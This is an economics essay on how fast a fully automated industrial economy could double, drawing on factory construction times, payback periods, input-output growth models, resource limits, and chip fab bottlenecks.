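How builders spend their inputs changes the requirement. These are the payback times that five-month doubling would need, calculated for several construction schedules:

| Construction schedule | Payback time needed |
|---|---|
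| Instant construction | 7.2 months |
| Fixed lag of two weeks | 6.8 months |
| Fixed lag of six months | 14 weeks |
| One-year build, inputs committed evenly | 12 weeks |
| Fixed lag of one year | 6 weeks |
| Two-year build, inputs committed evenly | 4 weeks |

Building factories in weeks would greatly relax the payback requirement for five-month doublings, but it would not be enough. With factories included, Davidson and Hadshar's robot estimate implies a payback time of roughly 10 to 19 months, before their adjustment for cheaper cognitive labour. That is too long even with instant construction. With a one-year construction lag, it implies doubling times of about 13 to 20 months.

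Davidson and Hadshar are probably right that the first robot doublings would take longer than five months, but mainly because the capital would take too long to pay for itself. Even if a one-year construction lag were halved, doubling in five months would require the full system to pay for itself in 14 weeks, about a third of the shortest time in that range.

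## How long plants take to build

The calculations so far have used round numbers for construction time, from two weeks to two years. Published figures for real factories range from about six months to well over two years, partly because they cover different periods. The period can start at the decision to invest, the permit or groundbreaking, and end when the building is complete, the first product is made or the plant reaches full output.

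### One factory, several durations

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of a very fast build. According to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, a public consultation on the factory's environmental impact opened on 24 October 2018, and the city government issued a permit for work to begin after 29 December. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai Revealed* puts site preparation in December and the groundbreaking in January 2019.

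The most frequently quoted construction time is 168 days, for Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory. These are working days from permits to a finished plant, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* gives the end point more exactly as the final electrical work. 168 working days take about six and a half months with a six-day week, or nearly eight months with a five-day week. The six-day reading fits better with Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021), which puts completion in July 2019. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the 168 days as calendar days and takes about six months as current best practice for large industrial facilities. Six months is slightly too short, and a plant with its wiring complete may not be producing anything yet.

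Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory took eight months to go from groundbreaking to trial production, according to Epoch AI. Tesla's update for the third quarter of 2019, quoted by The Driven, reported that the factory was building whole cars on a trial basis while the company was still working to obtain its manufacturing licence. The first buyers, 15 Tesla employees, received their cars 357 days after construction began, according to Wccftech's *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory*.

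| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Final electrical work | 168 working days (6.5 to 8 months) |
| Groundbreaking | Trial production | 8 months |
| Groundbreaking | First deliveries | just under 12 months |
| Environmental consultation | First deliveries | about 14 months |

Reaching full output takes longer still. When trial production began at Tesla's Shanghai plant, the plan was for 250,000 cars a year from the first phase and 500,000 from the whole site within another two to three years, according to China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production*.

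For estimating how fast an industrial base can grow, build time is usually best counted from groundbreaking, because consultations and permits take time but tie up very little steel or machinery. The best end point is steady production, which in Shanghai came some time after the first trial cars. A fair figure for this factory is therefore eight to twelve months, though part of the last four was spent getting a licence.

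### What ordinary plants take

*The Facts About Time-to-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) uses newspaper and trade-journal reports about new plants built by American listed companies. The average time to build was around two years in most industries. It did not change with the business cycle, and larger projects did not generally take longer. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned a project.

These two years include some planning. Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, explain that Koeva Brooks counted from a company's announcement that it would build to the end of construction. They also describe a 1960 survey by Mayer, who found that industrial plants took 7 months to plan and then 15 months to build. If the same split applied to Koeva Brooks's plants, planning would take about a third of the two years. The true share is probably smaller,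 because some planning comes before the announcement, so construction probably took between 16 months and two years.

Other averages differ for similar reasons. Krainer (1968) counted from the date a company's board approved the project and found that completion generally took two to three years. Montgomery (1995) counted only from the start of construction and found a mean of 17 months for American nonresidential buildings between 1961 and 1991.

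Planning can take as long as building. Millar and colleagues studied more than 80,000 American offices, shops, hotels and warehouses, and found that an average of 17 months passed between the start of planning and the start of construction. Weighted by cost, the average was more than 28 months. Factories may differ, but such a delay would have little effect on steady growth, because a company that expects to need ten more plants can design them and apply for permits while it builds the current ones. The delay matters to anyone who starts without approved plans.

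The most detailed current figures are official ones. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* covers American projects completed in 2024 and 2025. For manufacturing, the averages are:

| Cost of project | Months from start to completion |
|---|---|
| $100 million or more | 27.7 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 18.4 |
| $5 million to $10 million | 12.2 |
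| $1 million to $3 million | 8.5 |
| Under $250,000 | 2.5 |
| All projects | 11.3 |

The overall average of 11.3 months is a poor guide to how long a whole plant takes to build, because it gives a small job the same weight as a new factory. The figures for large projects are more relevant, and they have been fairly stable. In earlier editions of the table, manufacturing projects costing $10 million or more averaged 18.7 months for 2017–18 and 17.9 months for 2021–22.

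The strong effect of size seems to contradict Koeva Brooks, who found almost none. The most likely explanation is that the sample came from the trade press, which reports on new plants and ignores small works, so it included few projects with short construction times. Koeva Brooks also included part of the planning period, which may have obscured differences in construction time.

The Census Bureau measures construction time up to the completion of construction work, which can come well before steady output. According to its *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology*, owners report how much work they have done each month from start to completion. The bureau counts the installation of boilers, cranes and blast furnaces as construction, along with the platforms and girders that support production machinery, but it appears to leave out most of the production machinery. A company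 may therefore still have to install and adjust its machines after the recorded completion date, although this work often overlaps with construction.

### China, the West and converted plants

Epoch AI estimates that a factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and usually 10 to 12, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. The American average for large projects is consistent with the Western figure. The 6-to-9-month estimate is a judgement about how fast builders could work if demand were enormous and cost did not matter. It relies heavily on Tesla's Shanghai plant and assumes ordinary human engineers and workers.

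A more recent factory supports the lower range. Tesla broke ground on a battery plant in Shanghai in May 2024, and the plant began operating nine months later, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). It cost about $200 million, covers 200,000 square metres and can make up to 10,000 large battery units a year. The average American manufacturing project in the Census Bureau's top cost class cost slightly more, at $238 million, but took three times as long. The cost comparison is rough, because the Shanghai figure is for total investment and a dollar pays for more construction in China. The gap in time is more striking because the Shanghai figure includes the time needed to start operating, while the Census figure does not.

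Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Epoch AI gives the example of Ford's Louisville plant, where switching from petrol to electric vehicles took 8 to 10 months. Conversion is a quick way to get the first robot factories, but it reuses existing capacity without adding any. Once the spare car plants run out, further doubling requires building new factories.

Evidence on particular kinds of plant is uneven. The table lists single recent cases for assembly plants and, for other plants, American averages for the broader classes they belong to.

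| Kind of plant | What the figure measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Light assembly | Tesla's Shanghai battery plant, groundbreaking to operation (Shanghai Municipal Government) | 9 |
| Converted car plant | Ford's Louisville plant, refitting for electric vehicles (Epoch AI) | 8–10 |
| Chip fabs and steelworks | Average for all manufacturing projects of $100 million or more (Census Bureau) | 27.7 |
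| Data centres | Average for all office projects of $100 million or more (Census Bureau) | 28.8 |
| Power plants | Average for all private nonresidential projects of $100 million or more (Census Bureau) | 28.2 |

The last three rows are loose guides. A leading chip fab can cost more than $10 billion, over 40 times as much as the average project in its class. Since duration rises with cost, chip fabs probably take longer than 27.7 months. Data centres appear under offices because the official category of private office spending includes them, according to NAIOP's *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*. A data centre is a fairly simple building full of expensive equipment, so it may well take less time than an office tower of the same cost. The bureau does not publish a separate average for power plants, which vary widely, from solar farms to nuclear stations.

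### Waiting in a queue is not building

Project managers often report the lead time of a plant's slowest piece of equipment. The Project Production Institute's *Consequence of Lead Time on Capital Project Outcomes* reports that lead times of more than 24 months are not uncommon for major items such as pumps, transformers and valves. A lead time includes the wait before the supplier starts work as well as the time spent making the item, so a two-year lead time for a transformer does not mean that a plant with a transformer in it must take at least two years to build.

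Suppose a manufacturer finishes 100 transformers a month, has 2,000 orders waiting and needs four months to make each one. A new customer waits 20 months in the queue and receives the transformer after 24. Doubling the manufacturer's capacity would cut the queue to 10 months and the total lead time to 14, even though each transformer would still take four months to make.

Queues form when orders outgrow a supplier's capacity, which can easily happen at the start of a rapid expansion. In steady growth, however, transformer makers expand as fast as their customers, so the queue need not keep getting longer. The payback time already includes the cost of the extra transformer factories, so adding the queue to the construction lag would count the same shortage twice.

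Older surveys give some idea of delivery times in calmer markets. Tsoukalas (2009), in *Time to Build Capital*, cites one study in which American manufacturers waited an average of nine months for equipment, and another in which equipping a plant with new machinery took about eight months. These averages suggest that a two-year wait is unusual for equipment in general. But they cover many kinds of machinery, so the difference between them and 24 months can't be used to measure today's queues.

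A queue can still lengthen the lag if the buyer orders too late. Suppose a plant needs 12 months of building work, with inputs committed evenly over that time, and a transformer with a 24-month lead time. If the buyer orders the transformer a year before groundbreaking, the plant opens on time and the average input waits six months. If the buyer orders it at groundbreaking, the transformer takes no longer to make, but the otherwise complete plant stands idle for a year and the average wait rises to 18 months.

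### Records and averages

The Shanghai factory shows that a company can build a large car factory in less than a year, but not that most companies can. It became famous because it was built so fast, and most factories take longer, even in China. The nine-month battery plant makes it less likely that the first build was a fluke, but it had the same owner and is in the same district.

Both are also assembly plants, which take in finished parts such as motors and battery cells. Their suppliers include chemical works and metal plants, where much of the construction work is installing heavy process equipment. A growing industrial base needs those plants too, so the record for a car factory is not representative of the whole base.

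Averages can mislead in the other direction, because firms hurried only as much as was worth paying for at the time. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) use data on individual projects in India to study how building time responds to firms' decisions to speed up or postpone a project. In an economy that doubled every year, a month's delay would cost far more than it does now, so firms would have a stronger reason to hurry. The average is a reasonable starting point for today's methods, and the record shows that at least one type of plant can be built much faster.

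### Turning a duration into a lag

The lag is half the build duration if builders commit inputs evenly, and there is some evidence that they do. Tsoukalas cites Zhou (2000), who found that spreading costs roughly equally over the construction period best fit total American investment. In Italian data on buildings, however, spending appears to rise towards completion, which would make the lag less than half the build duration.

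The Census Bureau also publishes the share of a project's value that builders put in place each month. For private projects of $100 million or more, half the value is in place about a year after the start, and the average dollar of work is done after 13.6 months. These projects take 28.2 months on average, so the average time from work to completion is about 14.6 months, or 52% of the construction time. For projects of $10 million to $100 million, it is about 9.5 months out of 18.8. Half the construction time is therefore a good approximation of the average time between doing the work and completing the project.

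Two cases show how much the conversion matters. For Tesla's Shanghai factory, there were eight months between groundbreaking and trial production. Even spending gives a lag of four months. For a large American manufacturing project, subtracting 13.6 months from the average of 27.7 gives a lag of 14.1 months. The following doubling times come from the lag equation, with a payback time of one year, full reinvestment and no wear:

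| Case | Build duration | Lag | Doubling time | Doubling time if the whole build counted as lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai | 8 months | 4 months | 10.8 months | 12.8 months |
| Large US manufacturing project | 27.7 months | 14.1 months | 15.6 months | 20.9 months |

Treating the construction time as the lag makes the estimated American doubling time a third too long. The error is smaller for Shanghai because construction there is short compared with the payback time.

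Both lags are approximate. The American one uses the spending pattern of all large private projects, including offices and hospitals. It also combines an average that counts every project equally with a spending pattern that gives expensive projects more weight. Since expensive projects take longer, the true wait per dollar is probably somewhat more than 14 months. Production machinery shortens the average wait, because companies tend to install it late.

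Three months of commissioning would raise the American lag to 17.1 months and the doubling time to 16.8 months. The Shanghai factory made its first deliveries nearly four months after trial production. Counting it as productive only from those deliveries almost doubles its lag, to just under eight months, and raises the doubling time to nearly 13 months.

By the first measure, Tesla built its factory about three and a half times as fast as the average large American manufacturing project. With a one-year payback, an industry that always built at Tesla's speed would grow only about 1.4 times as fast as one that built at the American average.

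## Doubling time of a whole economy with its present methods

The effect of a construction lag depends on the payback time, and the one-year payback in the last few examples was an assumption. Measuring the actual payback time for a whole industrial base requires tracing every input back through its suppliers. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this with official accounts of what American industries buy from one another. It concludes that a fully automated economy that kept today's production methods and reinvested everything could double in about 14 months.

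### An economy with two industries

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machinery. Making a tonne of machinery uses up a tonne of steel. For each tonne of yearly output, a steelworks needs half a tonne of structural steel and half a tonne of machinery as capital, and a machine shop needs a tonne of each. A tenth of this capital wears out every year.

Suppose this economy makes 200 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of machinery a year. Its steelworks and its machine shops then each contain 100 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of machinery.

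| Tonnes | Steel | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 200 | 100 |
| Used up in making machinery | 100 | 0 |
| Replaces worn-out capital | 20 | 20 |
| Left for new plants | 80 | 80 |
| Capital already in place | 200 | 200 |
| Growth rate | 40% | 40% |

The economy produces enough of both goods to enlarge every plant at a rate of 40% a year, so it can keep the same proportions as it grows. At that rate it doubles in about 21 months.

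With any other mix, the economy grows more slowly. If it made 300 tonnes of steel and 100 of machinery, it would have enough spare steel to grow by 70% but only enough spare machinery to grow by 30%. New plants need both, so the economy would grow by 30% and the extra steel would pile up. With 150 tonnes of steel and 100 of machinery, scarce steel would limit growth to 19%. Making more steel per tonne of machinery raises the growth rate that the steel supply allows and lowers the rate that the machinery supply allows, so the two rates are equal at only one mix. That mix is two tonnes of steel to one of machinery, and it gives the maximum growth rate of 40%.

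### The general equation

With many industries, the same accounting gives

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, table A gives how much of every good the industry uses up, D how much it needs to replace worn-out capital, and B how much it must hold as capital. For steel in the example, the equation is 200 = 100 + 20 + 0.4 × 200. Household consumption and exports would normally also appear on the right, but the calculation sets them to zero to find the fastest possible growth.

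The equation usually has several solutions. If all the industries depend on one another, directly or through suppliers, the Perron–Frobenius theorem from matrix algebra guarantees that exactly one solution has positive output in every industry. The others require some industry to produce a negative amount. No other mix can sustain faster growth, because some good would always run short, as machinery or steel did in the example. The fastest-growing mix leaves out industries that supply nothing to the rest, such as toymaking.

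As for a single industry, a construction lag of L multiplies the corresponding entries of B by e^(gL). B then depends on the growth rate g, which is itself calculated from B. We can find g by guessing a value, adjusting B, solving for a new g, and repeating until g stops changing.

### Results for American industry

The official tables for 2017 list 402 industries, and the calculation uses the 398 that have a matching product category. Separate accounts record the amount of equipment and structures owned by about 70 broader industries. They divide this capital into some 60 types, such as trucks or metalworking machinery, and the model assigns each type to the industry that makes it. The model also adds two industries, robot-making and data centres. The inputs for a robot are a blend of those for machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%).

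These are the resulting growth rates per year. Each row keeps the adjustments in the rows above it.

| | Current utilisation | Full capacity in existing shifts | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
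| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With lags included, emergency utilisation, meaning wartime staffing around the clock, gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year and a doubling time of 1.2 years. If every machine ran 168 hours a week, the economy would double in about nine months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that a robot economy would fall between the two, since robots could service machines faster than people do but could not eliminate downtime. For plants that already run day and night, the 1.2-year figure is the safer guide.

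The fastest-growing mix looks very different from today's economy:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share has to grow about sixteenfold, and the time needed to get there is not part of the 1.2 years.

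The cost of machine labour clearly matters to growth, even though robots and data centres are a small part of the mix. The tables in Part 1 do not support Binder's claim that even a tenfold increase in this cost would not affect growth significantly. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before mining costs and lags. The doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 18. At current utilisation, it would be just over two years. Growth would still be very fast in both cases.

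The same method gives broadly similar results for other rich countries. The following rates assume free labour and use 2018 data from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations, with only 45 industries per country:

| Growth rate per year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 0.39–0.50 | Germany (0.39), Austria (0.44), Italy (0.45), Norway (0.45), Sweden (0.49), Japan (0.50) |
| 0.51–0.59 | Greece (0.51), Czechia (0.52), Denmark (0.53), United States (0.54), Slovakia (0.59) |
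| 0.64–0.68 | Belgium (0.64), Netherlands (0.64), New Zealand (0.64), Finland (0.66), France (0.68) |

The average is 0.54, which is also the American figure. This average leaves out Ireland (1.14), where multinational companies record profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom (0.92), whose capital data appear faulty. The comparison makes it unlikely that an oddity in the American accounts produced the main result. It is a weaker test of the method, because any error in the equation or in how statisticians value capital would affect all 18 countries. The comparison also leaves out China, the largest manufacturer.

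### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would push miners into poorer deposits, where each tonne of metal takes more equipment to extract. The model represents this by multiplying the capital that mines and wells need. With emergency utilisation, and with robots and computing included, growth falls from 0.79 a year to these rates:

| Where capital needs rise | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
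|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Mining metals would hardly slow growth during the first few doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year.

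Copper is the bulk metal most likely to become a problem as the economy grows. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock with present methods would take about as much again. That would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to about 0.37% and multiply capital costs per tonne by 1.4. In an economy ten times as large as today's, the grade would be about 0.15% and capital costs per tonne would be 3.3 times as high. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

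The total quantity of copper becomes a problem at about the same point. If copper use rose in proportion to capital, an economy ten times as large would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, but estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Present methods therefore could not continue unchanged for much more than three doublings. Industry would have to use aluminium for much of its wiring, which seems manageable. Most overhead power lines already contain aluminium, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper.

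Oil would run short sooner. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and roughly a third of that went into building the capital that exists today. Another 1.5 trillion barrels remain recoverable. Building the same amount of capital again would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel burned along the way, and growing the economy to five times its present size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

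Binder argues that even large increases in mining costs slow growth only a little, since mining is only about 1% of output. This is right for metals but not for fuel, because a tenfold rise in the capital needed for oil and gas would cut growth nearly in half.

Industry could instead run on electricity from other sources. The model breaks the cost of solar farms, wind turbines, batteries and reactors into steel, electronics and other goods, then replaces all fossil fuel with electricity. The growth rates below again assume emergency utilisation and include robots and computing, but not lags. Under the same assumptions, the growth rate with today's fuels is 0.79.

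| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Wind without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Only the nuclear and battery cases come close to describing a reliable supply, and four hours of storage would not get a solar grid through the night. The model also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. That ratio is reasonable for engines, which waste most of their fuel as heat, but too high for the many furnaces and kilns in heavy industry, where heat is the purpose. A real grid would need less storage than a single-source grid because it would mix sources.

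The headline growth rate of 0.59 probably allows too little for the switch to a renewable grid. It assumes twice as much mining and fuel capital, to cover both poorer ores and a costlier renewable grid. Before construction lags, that assumption lowers growth only to 0.70, while the nuclear and battery cases lower it to 0.50 and 0.45. With the same lags added, those two cases would fall to roughly 0.44 and 0.40, or doubling times of 19 to 21 months. An economy that had stopped burning fossil fuels would therefore probably take over a year and a half to double with these methods. This agrees with Binder, who puts the electrified doubling time closer to two years than to one.

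### Why long construction lags cost so little

The model uses one lag for structures and another for everything else. The table shows growth rates with emergency utilisation and with robots and computing included, before any increase in mining costs:

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
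| 0.1 year | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

In the slowest case, the average input to a building is used two years before the building is finished, which corresponds to a construction time of about four years. The economy still doubles in 18 months.

This is partly because structures are only about half of the capital, and the other half, equipment, starts work much sooner. A given wait also adds less to the cost of capital as growth slows. If the economy still grew at 0.79 a year, a two-year wait would make structures 4.9 times as costly. At 0.46 a year, it makes them 2.5 times as costly, and a six-month wait makes equipment about 1.3 times as costly. On average, capital costs a little less than twice as much, and growth falls by 42%.

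Growth of 0.79 a year without lags also corresponds to a payback time of about 15 months after allowing for wear. A payback time that long matters more than construction time, by the rule derived earlier for a single industry.

The headline figure uses lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. A six-month lag fits a one-year build, which is fast by American standards but ordinary in China. Large American manufacturing projects have a lag of about 14 months, and using that for structures would reduce growth from 0.59 to roughly 0.52 a year and lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to 16. One month for equipment also looks short for plants that need long commissioning, but judging by the grid, raising it to three months would add only about a month to the doubling time.

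Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests whether using only two lags is too crude. It gives each industry its own lag, adds commissioning time for complex plants such as chip fabs, and counts the time materials spend in transport and production, but not in suppliers' queues. Growth comes to 0.68 a year, against a stated 0.63 for the two-lag model. The grid above shows 0.66 for the same pair of lags, so the gap may be smaller. The detailed version assumes no regulatory delays and the fastest building times demonstrated. It therefore shows that the extra detail need not slow growth, but not that ordinary construction would be that fast.

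### How much people would consume

All the rates so far assume that people consume nothing from the growing part of the economy. The last row of the results replaces this with a standard model of saving, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is then

(g − ρ) / η,

where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how much less the planner values the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The published results fit a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With g at 0.59, this gives growth of about 0.32 a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. The planner reinvests a little over half of output, after replacing worn-out capital.

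Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. With the same ρ, the doubling time is 17 months if η is 1 and 34 months if η is 2. A dangerous world could raise ρ, since people who expect a catastrophe have less reason to save. In Part 2, *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving under such unusual conditions. The 0.32 is best read as an illustration of moderate saving rather than a forecast.

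Binder gives a simpler example in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. The example appears to leave out construction lags and more expensive mining. Including both would raise the doubling time to about 26 months, and it would be longer still if the reinvested half also had to cover replacing worn-out capital.

Competition could push reinvestment higher, because a government that feared its neighbour would not want to fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. But the same fear might lead governments to agree on limits, or to spend the output on weapons, which do not make more machines.

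Lack of demand could eventually end the growth, since people can use only so many cars, but it is unlikely to prevent the first few doublings. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, which would take about four years at the headline rate and seven with the Ramsey savings.

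The objection is stronger as a point about value. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, takes the goal of such an economy to be production weighted by the prices people would pay. By that standard, a machine that only helps to make more machines has no value unless the chain ends in something people want. Industry can still grow before consumption does. According to the turnpike theorem, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses in Part 2, a planner who looks far enough ahead should first build up industry in the fastest-growing mix, even if the planner ultimately wants only shoes, and switch to shoes near the end. It is harder to say whether real investors would be so patient, because they would need to believe that buyers or governments would still want the output when it arrived.

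### Prices, averages and fixed methods

The tables are in dollars, although the argument is about tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The growth rate is the same either way, as long as a dollar spent on a given good always buys the same amount of it. If steel in the two-industry economy cost $1,000 a tonne and machinery $5,000, every number in the accounts would change, but both goods would still grow at 40% a year.

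Large factories usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than shops and offices do, so a smelter gets more electricity per dollar than the average customer. An economy full of smelters would therefore need more power stations than the tables imply, so the calculated growth rate is probably a little too high.

Some evidence suggests that the dollar tables can track physical needs. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy did not become sixteen times as heavy in machinery during those five years, so the projection did not test the tables under a change that large.

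The estimates can also be wrong because each industry in the model is an average over many products, and a growing economy may need an unusual mix of them. Coarser tables seem to understate growth, if anything. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 71 industries instead of 398 in Part 2, the free-labour rate falls from 0.61 to 0.57, and the rate with robots and emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.71. More detail lets the model leave out products that growth does not need.

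However, most of the detail is in the tables of purchases. The figures for how much capital each industry owns cover only about 70 groups, so the model assumes that a chip fab needs the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, when it needs far more. If growth depends mainly on the most capital-intensive industries in these groups, the true growth rate is lower than the model's estimate. An average also doesn't show whether one slow-to-build product, such as advanced chips, might hold up all the others.

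Holding production methods fixed probably understates growth overall. Firms chose today's methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought a lot of durable, labour-saving machinery. As they did, the free-labour growth rate of American industry more than halved over the past seven decades, according to Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Cheap robot labour would make some less machine-intensive methods attractive again. The assumption overstates growth only for materials such as oil and copper, where present methods would eventually have to change.

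### If some work still needs people

The calculation also assumes full automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers is about bottlenecks. When Jones and Tonetti fit their weak-link model to historical data, growth accelerates remarkably slowly even after machines do most tasks.

This result is compatible with the input-output calculation because Jones and Tonetti study an economy moving toward full automation, while the calculation starts from one that is already fully automated.

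A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, thinks the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is, which seems fair.

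## Whether the slowest plants set the pace

Advanced computer chips are the product most often said to be one that could limit the growth of all the others, because robots and data centres cannot work without them. According to this bottleneck argument, making more chips requires building more chip factories, known as fabs, and a fab takes about three years to build, so the supply of chips, and of anything that needs them, cannot double in less than three years.

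This again mistakes build time for a minimum doubling time. The mistake is easier to see here because new fabs come from construction firms and machine makers, not from existing fabs, and these firms can work on many at once. Suppose fabs take three years to build, and an economy with 10 of them expects to double every year. It will need 80 fabs in three years, so 70 must be under construction now. If the 10 working fabs are 2% of the economy's capital, the other 70 cost as much as 14% of it. Paying for them so early slows growth, but the economy can still double in less than three years.

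### What a three-year fab costs

How much the fabs slow growth depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. Suppose that fabs are 2% of capital, that every input to a fab waits three years before it produces anything, and that all other capital starts work at once. Waiting multiplies the effective cost of the fabs by e^(gL), as in the lag equation. If the economy would grow at a rate g₀ with no delay, its actual growth rate g is the solution of

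g × (0.98 + 0.02 e^(3g)) = g₀.

| Doubling time if fabs opened instantly | Doubling time with three-year fabs | Effective cost of a fab | Effective cost of all capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.3 months | 6.5 times | 1.11 times |
| 3 months | 6.2 months | 55 times | 2.08 times |
| 1 month | 4.8 months | 189 times | 4.76 times |

In the first row, the economy grows 6.5-fold while a fab is under construction. Fabs therefore slow growth as much as if they made up 13% of the original capital cost instead of 2%, and the doubling time rises by little more than a month.

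An economy that tried to keep doubling every three months would double twelve times during one fab build, growing about 4,100-fold. Its unfinished fabs would cost about 80 times as much as all its capital in operation, which it could not pay for. Growth has to slow until the economy can afford the fabs it needs to have under way. It can do so at a doubling time of 6.2 months, when the unfinished fabs cost slightly more than all the capital in operation.

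In such a fast economy, a fab's construction time affects the doubling time more than its price does. Making fabs ten times cheaper would cut the doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.5, while halving their construction time would cut it to 4.2.

The example overstates how much fabs slow growth. If builders committed inputs evenly over the three years, the doubling times in the first two rows would be 12.5 and 4.9 months. But the example understates delays in the rest of the economy, where construction also takes time.

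### The dispute over semiconductors

In the comments on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that leading-edge chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and might be difficult to double every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of capital to be the main obstacle, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. The reader doubted that more spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

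The worked example supports Binder on delay. At Part 1's doubling time of about 14 months, fabs that take three years to build hardly matter as long as they are a small share of capital. But the example assumes that the chip industry can expand as fast as everything else if someone pays for it, which is what the reader doubted. Binder had not investigated this in detail and acknowledged that the model might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that, of the industries growth depends on, utilities are the slowest to expand. But its 71 industries combine chips with other electronics, so this finding doesn't rule out a chip bottleneck.

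Another reader asked whether the problem was chips in general or only the most advanced ones. Older types of chip would be much easier to make in greater numbers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

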